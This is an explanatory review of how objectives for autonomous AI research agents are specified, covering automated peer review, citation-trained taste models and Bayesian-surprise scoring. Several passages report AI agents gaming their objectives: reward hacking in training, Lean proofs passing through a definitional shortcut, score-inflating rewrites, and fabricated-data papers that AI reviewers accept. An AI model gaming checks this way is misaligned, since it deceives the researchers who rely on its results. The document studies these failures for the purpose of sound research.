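# Objectives for autonomous AI research agents: how to specify valuable scientific discovery

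## What an objective does in an autonomous research agent

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research without a person directing each one. It may form an idea, write code, run an experiment, analyse the data and write up the result. Most are large language models connected to tools, such as a search engine for papers and an environment for running programs. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes several, including Robin, which the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse built. Robin searched the literature, identified a possible drug for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data.

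An objective determines which ideas an autonomous research agent pursues and which results it reports when nobody directs each step. It is the score, or set of conditions, that developers use to select the agent's ideas, experiments or papers, or to train the agent itself. It has to be computable because a program may apply it hundreds of times with no scientist watching. But scientists rarely have to say in computable terms what makes a result worth finding.

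### One cycle of research

Suppose a public-health institute gives an agent ten years of records on 20,000 adults, in a table with sixty columns covering weight, sleep, income, medicines and diagnoses. The institute asks no particular question. It lets the agent test 500 hypotheses and wants to hear whatever is worth knowing.

The institute is invented, but real agents have been set up this way. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave an agent 21 datasets, including donor records from a brain atlas of Alzheimer's disease, and a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. They call this open-ended discovery, as opposed to goal-driven discovery, where a user supplies the research question. Five hundred hypotheses can cover only a fraction of the possibilities. A dataset with 60 columns has 1,770 pairs of columns, and an analyst could test each pair again in men, in women, in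 the old and in the poor.

The agent starts the cycle by reading the column descriptions and proposing a hypothesis, such as that people who sleep less than six hours gain more weight over the next decade. It also writes down why the hypothesis matters and how to test it. Then it checks the literature. The AI Scientist, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, can query a database of papers for up to ten rounds, and it discards ideas that resemble existing work too closely.

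Next the agent writes a program that selects the participants, adjusts for age and income, and fits a statistical model. It runs the program, and if the program crashes, it reads the error message and tries to fix the problem. It then decides from the output whether the data support the hypothesis, and uses its notes on that decision to make the next proposal, which might be that the effect appears only in people who take a certain medicine. At the end it writes a paper from its notes and plots, section by section, and looks up the citations.

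### Where a score acts

An agent can generate far more hypotheses than it can test, so developers need a rule for choosing which to test. In one version of The AI Scientist, the model that proposes an idea also rates it from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.

After each experiment, the agent must either continue a line of work or leave it, and a score can guide that choice. The later version of The AI Scientist arranges its experiments as a tree, and a language model chooses which branches to extend based on performance figures, how training progressed and the quality of the plots. Agarwal and colleagues search a tree of hypotheses, guided by how much each result changed a model's beliefs. For the health dataset, the score determines whether the next forty tests examine sleep or medicines.

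Scores are also used to judge the finished paper. An automated reviewer is a language model that reads a paper and returns a peer review with scores and an accept or reject decision. Yamada and colleagues used one both to rate papers and to compare configurations of their own system.

The remaining use of an objective is training. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to predict which of two papers from the same field and year had more citations. A second model then wrote a group of follow-up ideas to a given paper, and the first model compared every idea with every other. Each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Training on that reward made the second model more likely to produce ideas like the winners. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) reports that a model trained against a learned impact reward beat both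 an untrained baseline and a model trained only on examples, under every evaluator. However, the evaluators judged likely impact, and nobody had yet carried out the ideas to see what came of them.

A bad training reward does more lasting harm than a bad selection score because it changes the model, and the error then affects every later project that uses that model. A bad selection score wastes experiments only in the runs that use it, and developers can replace it the next day.

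*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the objective of a pipeline like The AI Scientist as a single sum:

J = λ₁·S_benchmark(e) + λ₂·S_novelty(h) + λ₃·S_paper(p) + λ₄·S_review(p) − λ₅·C(z)

Here e is the experimental output, h the idea, p the manuscript and z the whole run. The S terms are scores, C is a cost, and each λ is a weight. The formula is an outsider's summary, since the system itself uses the scores at separate stages. No term in the formula represents whether the finding is true.

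### Validity, novelty and importance

A finding is valid if it accurately reflects the data and is based on work the agent actually did. It is novel to the extent that it differs from what some body of knowledge already contains. Its importance is how much it matters for understanding, further research or practice.

The health dataset could yield results that have only one of the three properties: validity, novelty or importance. The agent might report that participants with larger waists weigh more, which is valid, but clinicians already know it and nobody will do anything differently. It might report that people born on a Tuesday hear slightly better with the left ear at sixty. That claim is novel because no paper contains it, but it is an accident of running many tests and would change nothing even if it held. Or the agent might report that a daily multivitamin halves the risk of stroke,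 which others have claimed before, based on a figure produced by a coding error that dropped the participants who died. This claim is neither valid nor new, but it would matter a great deal if it were true. Strictly speaking, it is not important either, because only a valid finding can be.

The three properties also call for different checks. Validity can be tested by rerunning the code and inspecting the data. Checking novelty requires a search, and the result depends on which sources the search covers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a screening tool for mathematics that found nothing when the earlier source was outside its collections. Importance mostly becomes clear years later, so a score that an agent computes on the day of the result can at best capture interestingness, the judgement that something deserves attention, made before anyone knows its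 effects.

Agents can do well on one property and poorly on another. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a semi-autonomous attempt on 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that reviewers graded, 63 were correct and 13 meaningful, most of them rediscoveries. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 runnable systems and found that 83% came with released code, but only 38% reported any method of checking novelty.

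### Posed and unposed problems

Some objectives are much easier to write than others. If the goal is a faster program, the developer can test each candidate for correctness and score it by its running time. If the goal is to prove a stated theorem, the developer can use Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which pair a language model with an automatic scorer, have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms, but a person still had to formulate each problem and supply an evaluator that takes little compute.

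Even a proof checker verifies only part of what researchers want. Lean establishes that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but someone must still check that the statement matches the intended claim. In one swarm of research agents that Gusev and Bernal Neira discuss, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call solving a posed task the easy problem of science and posing it the hard problem. A task is easy in this sense if the inputs, the outputs and the way to compare an output with the truth are clear from the start, however much engineering the solution takes. Their example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists originally wanted to explain the physical process by which a protein folds. AlphaFold2's designers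 set the narrower task of predicting the final shape from the sequence of amino acids. That change gave them a measurable error to reduce and plenty of usable data, but it left the folding process unexplained.

Posing a problem, on this account, means specifying a domain (the phenomena a theory has to explain) and constraints (what an acceptable theory must respect). Lavoisier's work on oxygen is an example. Most continental European chemists of his time did not think air took part in chemical combination and did not routinely measure it. Lavoisier brought air into the domain, and only then could he require that the weights before and after a reaction balance. A program called STAHLp later "rediscovered" oxygen from two beliefs that its developers had selected and encoded, so they had posed the problem before the program ran.

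The instruction to "find something worth knowing" in a health dataset leaves the domain and the constraints open. The agent has to decide which outcomes matter and whether a correlation is enough or it needs to find a cause. Battleday and Gershman conclude that taste is part of the technical problem, because without some view of what is interesting there is nothing to optimise.

Their 2024 claim that only humans could solve the hard problem now looks too strong. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a scope, which could be as wide as a whole field, but no fixed problem or evaluator. They told the agents to make real, correct, useful progress and not to stop. Within weeks the agents had chosen their own directions and produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific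 error in the part they had checked, and estimated that a full review would take months.

So one can state the open-ended goal in plain words and get work worth reading. But the experiment leaves the meaning of "useful" to the model's judgement, and the people who must evaluate that judgement have a backlog of reading.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and specification gaming

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what one wants, such as citations for impact or a reviewer's score for scientific quality. Every objective for open-ended research relies on one. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

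That is too pessimistic as a universal rule. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and ask what happens to the average of G among items whose M exceeds a threshold, as the threshold rises. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, the average of G keeps rising, even though the proxy loses its correlation with the goal among the top items. They call this the benign case. In the weak case, the average stalls below the goal's maximum. In the strong case, it falls to the goal's minimum as the proxy rises, and they construct an example of this with rare but enormous errors.

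Which case applies to a research agent depends on its errors. Bugs are a concern because they can produce effects larger than any real one in the data, as when a program reads missing blood-pressure values as zero. If the agent ranks its 500 results by effect size, the result caused by the bug may rank first.

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead. A research agent that earns credit for each statistically significant result could similarly earn it by showing that weight in kilograms predicts weight in pounds. Reward hacking has already occurred during training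 on research tasks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning under pure reinforcement learning, and adds a preliminary stage of training on worked examples.

### Early interestingness scores

Programmers wrote rules to score interestingness decades before language models. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh) surveys five programs from 1976 to 1997 that invented mathematical concepts and conjectures. The oldest, Douglas Lenat's AM, started with 115 elementary concepts and 242 hand-written rules. It kept an agenda of up to 4,000 tasks and ranked them with a formula that included a fixed weighted sum of numerical worths. One rule rated a concept as dull if several attempts had found few examples of it. Another raised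 the rating of a concept that AM had reached in more than one way.

The user influenced much of what AM rated as interesting. Of its 43 rules for rating concepts, 33 spread interest that had arisen elsewhere, so when Lenat named a concept he liked, the search concentrated around it. Lenat later extended this work in another program, Eurisko.

The survey finds six kinds of measure across the five programs: plausibility, novelty, surprise, applicability, comprehensibility and usefulness for a task. It also finds that programs can use the same measure differently. The concept of an even prime has only one example, the number 2. One program might discard the concept for having so few examples, while another might value it because "2 is the only even prime" makes a neat conjecture.

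AM rediscovered known mathematics, and the survey credits it with no new results. Graffiti, a program by Siemion Fajtlowicz, did better with a narrower aim. It looked for inequalities between numerical properties of graphs and kept a conjecture only if it gave a tighter bound than all earlier ones for at least one graph in its database. More than 60 mathematical papers investigate its conjectures. Colton and colleagues advise developers to set a definite task if possible, and otherwise to use general measures of interest.

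Researchers who build agents on language models now take four main approaches to the second situation. Some predict how peer reviewers would rate a piece of work and prefer whatever would score best. Others measure how much a result changes an observer's beliefs and direct the agent toward the evidence that changes them most. A third group leaves the question to scientists, who also write down the conditions a successful answer must meet. A fourth group gives the agent several goals at once and lets them change as the research goes on.

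## Scoring research by predicted peer review

Conferences, journals and funders use expert reviews to decide which research deserves attention. Developers of research agents can imitate this process by training or prompting a model to predict what reviewers would say.

There is a good case for scoring an agent's research by how a model predicts peer reviewers would judge it. Reviewers weigh validity, novelty and importance together, using standards that nobody has written down as rules, and a model can learn from their many public decisions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, add that a field's record may be more reliable than any of its members. They cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which individual reviewers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Yet thousands of these noisy decisions, made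 over decades, sort work into fairly consistent tiers. A model that learns from the whole record might therefore judge better than a single reviewer. It can also score every output, including when an agent produces 500 results a night and no institute could find enough human referees.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) argues against automated review but cites a large survey from the AAAI 2026 conference in which participants preferred AI-generated reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including the identification of technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

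### The AI Scientist, step by step

The AI Scientist's first prompt tells the language model to act as an ambitious doctoral student hoping to publish a significant contribution. In the simpler of the system's two versions, Yamada and colleagues give the model a working program to start from. The model proposes batches of ideas, many of them variations on earlier ones in a growing archive. For each idea, it writes a hypothesis and an experimental plan and adds its own ratings.

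A model's ratings of its own ideas are a weak check. The filter that removes ideas too close to published papers adds some outside evidence, but an idea can pass it because nobody thought the idea was worth trying.

The more open-ended version writes its own starting code and works in four stages. It builds a prototype, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then runs ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to see what each contributes. In each stage it builds a tree of experiments, and each node holds one experiment's code, results and plots. The system labels a node buggy if the program crashes or if an image-reading model detects problems in the plots. It then has a preset probability of trying to repair a buggy node. Otherwise GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picks a working node to improve. At the end of each stage, a model chooses the most promising node as the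 root of the next stage, and the system abandons the other branches. Plot quality is one of GPT-4o's criteria, so it can affect which line of research continues.

The automated reviewer evaluates the finished paper. It runs on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and follows the official reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It writes five separate reviews, each with scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, and a provisional decision. Another model call then acts as the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reports at a real conference, and writes a meta-review with the final decision.

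In Yamada and colleagues' tests, scores rose with the number of experiments per paper and with the release date of the underlying language model, which accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). Both findings depend on how good the reviewer is.

### How closely the automated reviewer matches people

Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer on papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. Papers from 2017 to 2024 might have been in the model's training data, while those from 2025 came after its training cutoff. The human benchmark came from NeurIPS 2021, where two committees had independently judged the same papers.

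| Measure | Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. The automated reviewer does as well as people on this measure, but its error rates are reversed. When two human committees review the same papers, one rejects about half of the papers the other accepted and accepts 17% of those the other rejected. The automated reviewer rejects 17% of the accepted papers and accepts about half of the rejected ones.

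That leniency does more harm when good papers are rare. Suppose a laboratory's agents write 1,000 papers, of which 100 deserve acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, the automated reviewer would accept 83 of the 100 good papers and 468 of the other 900, so only about 15% of the accepted papers would deserve it. At the human error rates, a committee would accept 48 good papers and 153 others, and about 24% would deserve it. A laboratory that wants to miss as few good papers as possible might still prefer the automated reviewer as a first screen, if someone reads the 551 papers that pass.

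The human figures come from different papers at a different conference, and Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not exact. The difference affects the F1 score, on which the automated reviewer appears to be well ahead. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted papers that deserve acceptance) with recall (the share of deserving papers that are accepted). For the same error rates, it rises when deserving papers are more common. ICLR accepted about 44% of the papers in the 2025 sample, while the NeurIPS committees accepted 22.7% of theirs. At the NeurIPS acceptance rate, the automated reviewer's error rates would give an F1 between 0.46 and 0.49, and its advantage over people would disappear.

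Human peer review is also a low benchmark. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers duplicated 882 submissions and sent the copies to separate committees, which did not know about the experiment. The committees reached different decisions on 23.0% of the papers, compared with an expected 35.1% for random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Some of these differences were harmless, since 48% of responses to a follow-up survey described a borderline paper with no real disagreement.

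But the two committees agreed least about the highest-rated papers. If the conference had taken only the papers recommended for talks and spotlights, the committees would have chosen 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers and agreed on three, which is only 3% better than chance. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring idea works in this range, where the human judgements it tries to predict are least informative.

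Review scores are also poor predictors of which good papers will be influential. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) re-examined a similar experiment at NeurIPS 2014 and attributed half of the variation in quality scores to the reviewers' subjective opinions. After seven years, they found no correlation between scores and citations among the accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. This suggests that a predicted review score would be more useful for discarding weak work than for ranking the rest.

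### The workshop test

With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of their system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The successful paper reported a negative result about a method meant to help neural networks generalise. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as the protocol required for every AI-generated paper.

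People gave the system the workshop's theme, filtered its outputs at each stage and chose the three manuscripts, but did not edit them. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the developer's own account, describes the three as those the team considered best. It adds that the organisers did not meta-review the successful paper and could in theory still have rejected it.

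The workshop was also fairly easy to get into. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so about two of three ordinary submissions would have been accepted on average. The team reviewed the papers itself and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. The system made some embarrassing mistakes, such as crediting a well-known type of neural network to the wrong author.

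Three papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the test showed that an agent could write a paper that human reviewers would pass at this level. The test provides little evidence about the automated reviewer as an objective, because people chose what to submit.

### Learning taste from citations and journals

Other researchers train models on what happened to papers after review. Tong and colleagues defend citations as a signal with David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. On this view, a citation count is a joint verdict that thousands of researchers reach over many years.

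Tong and colleagues trained a judge model on 720,341 pairs of papers to pick the more-cited paper in each pair, using little more than titles and abstracts. In testing, an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders. The best version scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training and slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model. On papers from 2025, after the training period, it scored 83.1%. The gain from training also persisted when they compared papers linked to the same faculty member or papers on closely similar topics, so a famous name or a fashionable subject cannot fully explain it.

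The same judge picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of 611 pairs of ICLR submissions. This is compatible with Cortes and Lawrence's finding of no correlation between review scores and citations, because that finding covered only accepted papers. Conference submissions also include many weak papers, for which scores and citations do correlate.

The evidence that such a judge improves an agent's ideas is thinner. Tong and colleagues used a small version of the judge to train an idea generator, then asked three other language models to compare its proposals with those of the untrained generator. The trained generator won for 81.5% of 200 seed papers. When they repeated the training with an ordinary language model that had learned nothing from citations as the judge, the trained generator still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against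 a language model's preferences, whether or not that model had learned from citations, and the graders were also language models.

*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* criticises this design because it compares papers with different goals, which lets a model succeed by noticing popular topics or impressively phrased results. To avoid this, the researchers extracted a research goal and an idea from each paper, left out the results, and trained a model to predict from these which of five levels the idea's citations per year would fall into. The levels ranged from about 0.3 or fewer to 40 or more. The model predicted the correct level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, and was within one level 90.6% of the time.

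As a training reward, this model raised the share of generated ideas that evaluators judged impactful from 30.66% to 51.66%. Training the generator only to imitate ideas from real papers lowered the share to 26.61%. The reward model is wrong about the exact level more than half the time, and a generator trained against it will also learn to produce the ideas it overrates. The researchers trained the reward model and the generator on separate sets of papers to reduce this risk, but this does not remove a bias that the reward model has already learned.

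Gong and colleagues object to scoring research by citations at all. Citations take years to accumulate, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and aren't available to reviewers when they decide on a paper. Gong and colleagues instead trained models to predict the tier of the journal that published each paper, using papers from eight social sciences. The models read a short pitch with the research question and theoretical framing but no methods or results. The four tiers were equally common, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

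In management research, the best trained model reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of a panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and an average of 31.1% for eleven leading general-purpose models. Accuracy in the other fields ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The models' more confident predictions were more likely to be correct, so a laboratory could accept those and have people judge the rest.

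The experiment does not show that these models judge research better than editors do. The editors had to guess the outcome from a question alone, while the journals based their decisions on full papers. The models may have learned which questions prestigious journals tend to publish. That is useful to an author choosing where to submit, but it could steer an agent away from good questions that those journals have neglected. Gong and colleagues call the journal tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, and do not treat it as the true quality of a paper.

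*ReviewGuard* (2026) combines the two signals by training an automated reviewer to match later citations instead of the consensus of human reviewers. It first converts a paper's citation count c into a target rating, ĉ = min(10, c/5), so that 50 citations are enough for the maximum. For a predicted rating r, the reward is:

R = 10 − 1.8·|r − ĉ| + 4·B

B equals 1 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the reviewer rated it highly enough, and 0 otherwise. A careful replication study that only five later papers cite has a target of 1. A reviewer earns a reward of 1 for giving it a 6 for solid work, but the full 10 for giving it a 1. A flawed paper with 60 citations, many of them from critics, has a target of 10. Training on this reward teaches a reviewer to predict attention, so sound work that attracts little attention will score badly.

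### Unsound papers that score well

An automated reviewer's average accuracy on ordinary papers is a poor predictor of how well it will work as an objective. Most of the papers in these tests are by human authors writing for human readers. An agent selected or trained on an automated score will increasingly do whatever raises that score, including things unrelated to the science.

Baumann and colleagues measured how much rewriting a paper, without any new experiments, changes the scores AI reviewers give it. They had a language model rewrite the text of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. The rewritten versions used more hedging and more words of emphasis, such as "robust". Some added interpretations that the results did not support.

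The higher scores could be deserved if the rewrites made the papers clearer. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make a manuscript more readable, but point out that nobody checked these rewrites and that the underlying evidence had not changed. The gain was a modest half a point, and the experiment tested only AI reviewers, though the same changes might also sway human reviewers. Still, the result weakens the finding that The AI Scientist's automated scores rose with successive language models. Newer models write better prose, which may explain some of the rise.

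Papers with no research behind them can also pass AI review. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote papers on invented data. A panel of three AI reviewers, which could not run code, accepted up to 82.0% of them, often while flagging concerns about integrity.

A common way to make automated reviews more reliable is to average or merge several of them in an ensemble, as The AI Scientist does. The same model may give a paper a 5 on one run and a 7 on the next, and averaging reduces this random variation. But it doesn't reduce errors that all the reviewers share. Suppose the error in a single review has a variance of 1, and half of that variance is common to every reviewer while the rest is independent. Averaging five reviews reduces the variance to 0.6, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 0.5.

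AI reviewers appear to have a lot in common. Baumann and colleagues found that their scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Their comments were also similar. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers, though biased and inconsistent, make different errors that partly cancel out. An AI reviewer may apply the same standard to everyone, but they point out that a trick that works on a widely used model works everywhere, while one that works on a person may fail on the next. They also compared how well human and AI reviews predicted the final decision on 8,015 ICLR papers that had received both. Human scores had an AUC of 0.822 and AI scores 0.710, where AUC is the probability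 that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. This comparison probably overstates the human advantage, because only 21% of all the reviews were AI-generated, so the human averages would usually draw on more reviews per paper.

### Reviewers that run the code

A more promising response is to give the reviewer the code and data as well as the paper. For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that reruns a project's experiments, checks whether the findings hold on new models or data, and completes a pass-or-fail checklist. They tested it on 30 projects about the inner workings of neural networks, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. It agreed with human experts on more than 80% of judgements. Agreement fell to about 45% when they removed either its access to the code or its ability to run the code.

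The evaluator found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts had found, and 51 that they had missed. In one project the agent reported a correlation of 0.66, which it had calculated on only some of the examples, but the rerun produced 0.72. However, the sample is small, and the three experts, one per project, were members of the research team. Reviewers that did not run code were unreliable in different ways. The versions of the evaluator without code execution tended to fail too much work, while Yamada and colleagues' reviewer was too lenient.

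The system in *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) checks a paper one claim at a time. It looks for earlier work that undermines a claim of novelty, reworks derivations and compares the described method with the code. It also runs the experiments if the budget allows. A result counts as evidence only if the dataset, metric and model all match the claim. If the code fails to run, the system may fix file paths or missing software up to three times, but it may not alter the experiment. Finally, the system labels each claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

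FactReview was tested on 300 papers, 52 of them AI-generated. It wrongly labelled as supported 6.8% of the claims that human annotators considered flawed or questionable, compared with 15.3% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, given the same instructions and budget, and 29.6% for a single call to a language model. FactReview's extra caution meant that it confirmed slightly fewer of the sound claims than Codex did (77.6% versus 81.7%). In a separate study of 36 papers, human reviewers found 9.4 problems per paper with FactReview's help and 5.6 without it, and they took 74.1% less time when they had its help.

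*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that reviewers read a document the conference generates from the results of running the submitted code. Authors could improve the code, revise their list of claims or submit a rebuttal, but they could not edit the document. This would remove most of the benefit of polishing the text.

All of these methods need records that research agents often don't provide. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the 24 systems they examined release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A laboratory that operates its own agents can solve this by keeping the records itself.

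Running the code mainly improves the check on validity, and someone still has to decide whether the finding was worth having. If an agent reports that people with larger waists weigh more, the code will run, the numbers will match and the claim will be supported. FactReview doesn't recommend accepting or rejecting a paper, and *Review the Code, Not the Story* also leaves the scientific judgement to human reviewers.

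## Scoring results by how far they change beliefs

Some researchers hold that a result is a discovery to the extent that it changes an informed observer's beliefs, so an agent's objective should be to find the evidence that changes them most. For example, the finding that people with larger waists weigh more would not count as a discovery, because it would not change an informed observer's beliefs.

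The main attraction of this objective is that a program can compute it using only the observer's beliefs before and after seeing the evidence, without deciding what "interesting" means. A refuted hypothesis can score as highly as a confirmed one, so the agent gains nothing by hiding its failures. Polished prose doesn't raise the score, because the score comes from the experiment before anyone writes the paper. Once the observer has absorbed a finding, repeating it should score zero, which pushes the agent to look for something else. Agarwal and colleagues, who built AutoDiscovery around this idea, add that a model can't reliably imitate people's judgement of what is interesting because people disagree about it too much.

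### Information gain, compression progress and Bayesian surprise

Statisticians use a version of this idea to plan experiments. The experimenter assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and works out how each outcome of an experiment would change those probabilities. The average size of the change, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is the experiment's expected information gain. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

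D(after ‖ before) = Σ after(i) · ln[after(i) / before(i)]

The sum runs over the possible states i. It is zero if nothing changes, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Suppose a researcher thinks a drug has a 50% chance of working and has a test that will settle the question. Either result would change her beliefs by 0.69 nats, so the expected information gain is 0.69 nats. If she is already 99% sure that the drug works, the expected gain is only 0.06 nats, because the test will almost certainly confirm what she thinks. But if the drug fails, which she gives a 1% chance, her beliefs change by 4.6 nats. Expected information gain helps her choose which experiment to run, and surprise measures how far a particular result changed her beliefs.

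Research on artificial curiosity also led to similar measures. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) traces the history of this research, much of it by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the paper. Early designs rewarded a learning program whenever its predictions failed. Such a program can get stuck watching television static, because it will never predict the next pattern of dots. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Later designs instead rewarded learning progress, the rate at which prediction errors shrink, so a program gets no reward for watching static, where its errors don't shrink.

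Schmidhuber also expressed this reward as compression progress. The program earns reward when it finds a regularity that lets it store its past observations in less space. For example, it can store ten years of tide tables in far less space once it has found the periods of the sun and moon, but it earns no reward for static, which has no regularity to find.

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi introduced Bayesian surprise in 2005, in work on human attention. It is the divergence between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing some data. In principle, television static produces no Bayesian surprise in a viewer who already believes the dots are random, because seeing more of them doesn't change that belief.

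### Improbable combinations and later impact

Agarwal and colleagues cite *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) as evidence that surprise matters in science. Shi and Evans used tens of millions of papers and patents to model which keywords, and which cited journals, were likely to appear together. Work with improbable combinations tended to have more impact and often came from outsiders to the field. An earlier version, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019), reports that a new combination's improbability predicted up to half of its likelihood of winning unusually many citations and major awards.

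This supports AutoDiscovery's objective only indirectly, because it concerns a different kind of surprise. Shi and Evans measured how unusual a paper's ingredients were, which can be calculated before any experiment is run. A study of sleep that borrowed its methods from geology would count as improbable even if it found nothing. AutoDiscovery measures how far a result changes beliefs, and that result may come from two ordinary columns of a health dataset. Published papers are also a selective sample, since many improbable projects fail and never reach a journal.

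*Atypical combinations and scientific impact*, an analysis of 17.9 million papers, found that the highest-impact work mostly combined earlier research in very conventional ways but added a few unusual combinations. Papers with this mixture were twice as likely to be highly cited, which suggests that the most influential papers may not be the most unusual ones.

### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

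AutoDiscovery, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), cannot observe a language model's beliefs directly, so it estimates them from repeated answers. Before running an experiment, it asks the model whether the hypothesis is true, 30 times with GPT-4o or 8 times with o4-mini. The answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. After the experiment, AutoDiscovery shows the model the results and asks again the same number of times.

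It then turns the votes into a Beta distribution, a curve that describes how plausible each degree of support between 0 and 1 is. Beta(α, β) has a mean of α/(α + β), and it becomes narrower as α and β grow. AutoDiscovery starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every value as equally plausible, and adds the votes. For n votes in each round, of which k₁ are "true" before the experiment and k₂ after it, the two distributions are:

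Prior: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

Posterior: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. Even if the divergence is large, AutoDiscovery counts a result as surprising only if the mean also crosses 0.5, so that the model's belief switches from one side to the other. Moving to or from a mean of exactly 0.5 also counts as a crossing.

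Take the hypothesis that people who sleep less than six hours gain more weight, with 10 votes in each round. Suppose 8 of the first 10 votes are "true". The prior is then Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. The agent analyses the data and finds no such effect, and only 1 of the next 10 votes is "true". The posterior is Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45, so the belief has crossed 0.5. The divergence is:

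D = ln[B(9, 3) / B(10, 12)] + 1·ψ(10) + 9·ψ(12) − 10·ψ(22)

D = 8.871 + 2.252 + 21.984 − 30.681 ≈ 2.43 nats

B and ψ are the beta and digamma functions. If the second round had again produced 8 "true" votes, the posterior would have been Beta(17, 5), with a mean of 0.77. The divergence would have been only 0.08 nats, and the result would not have counted as surprising.

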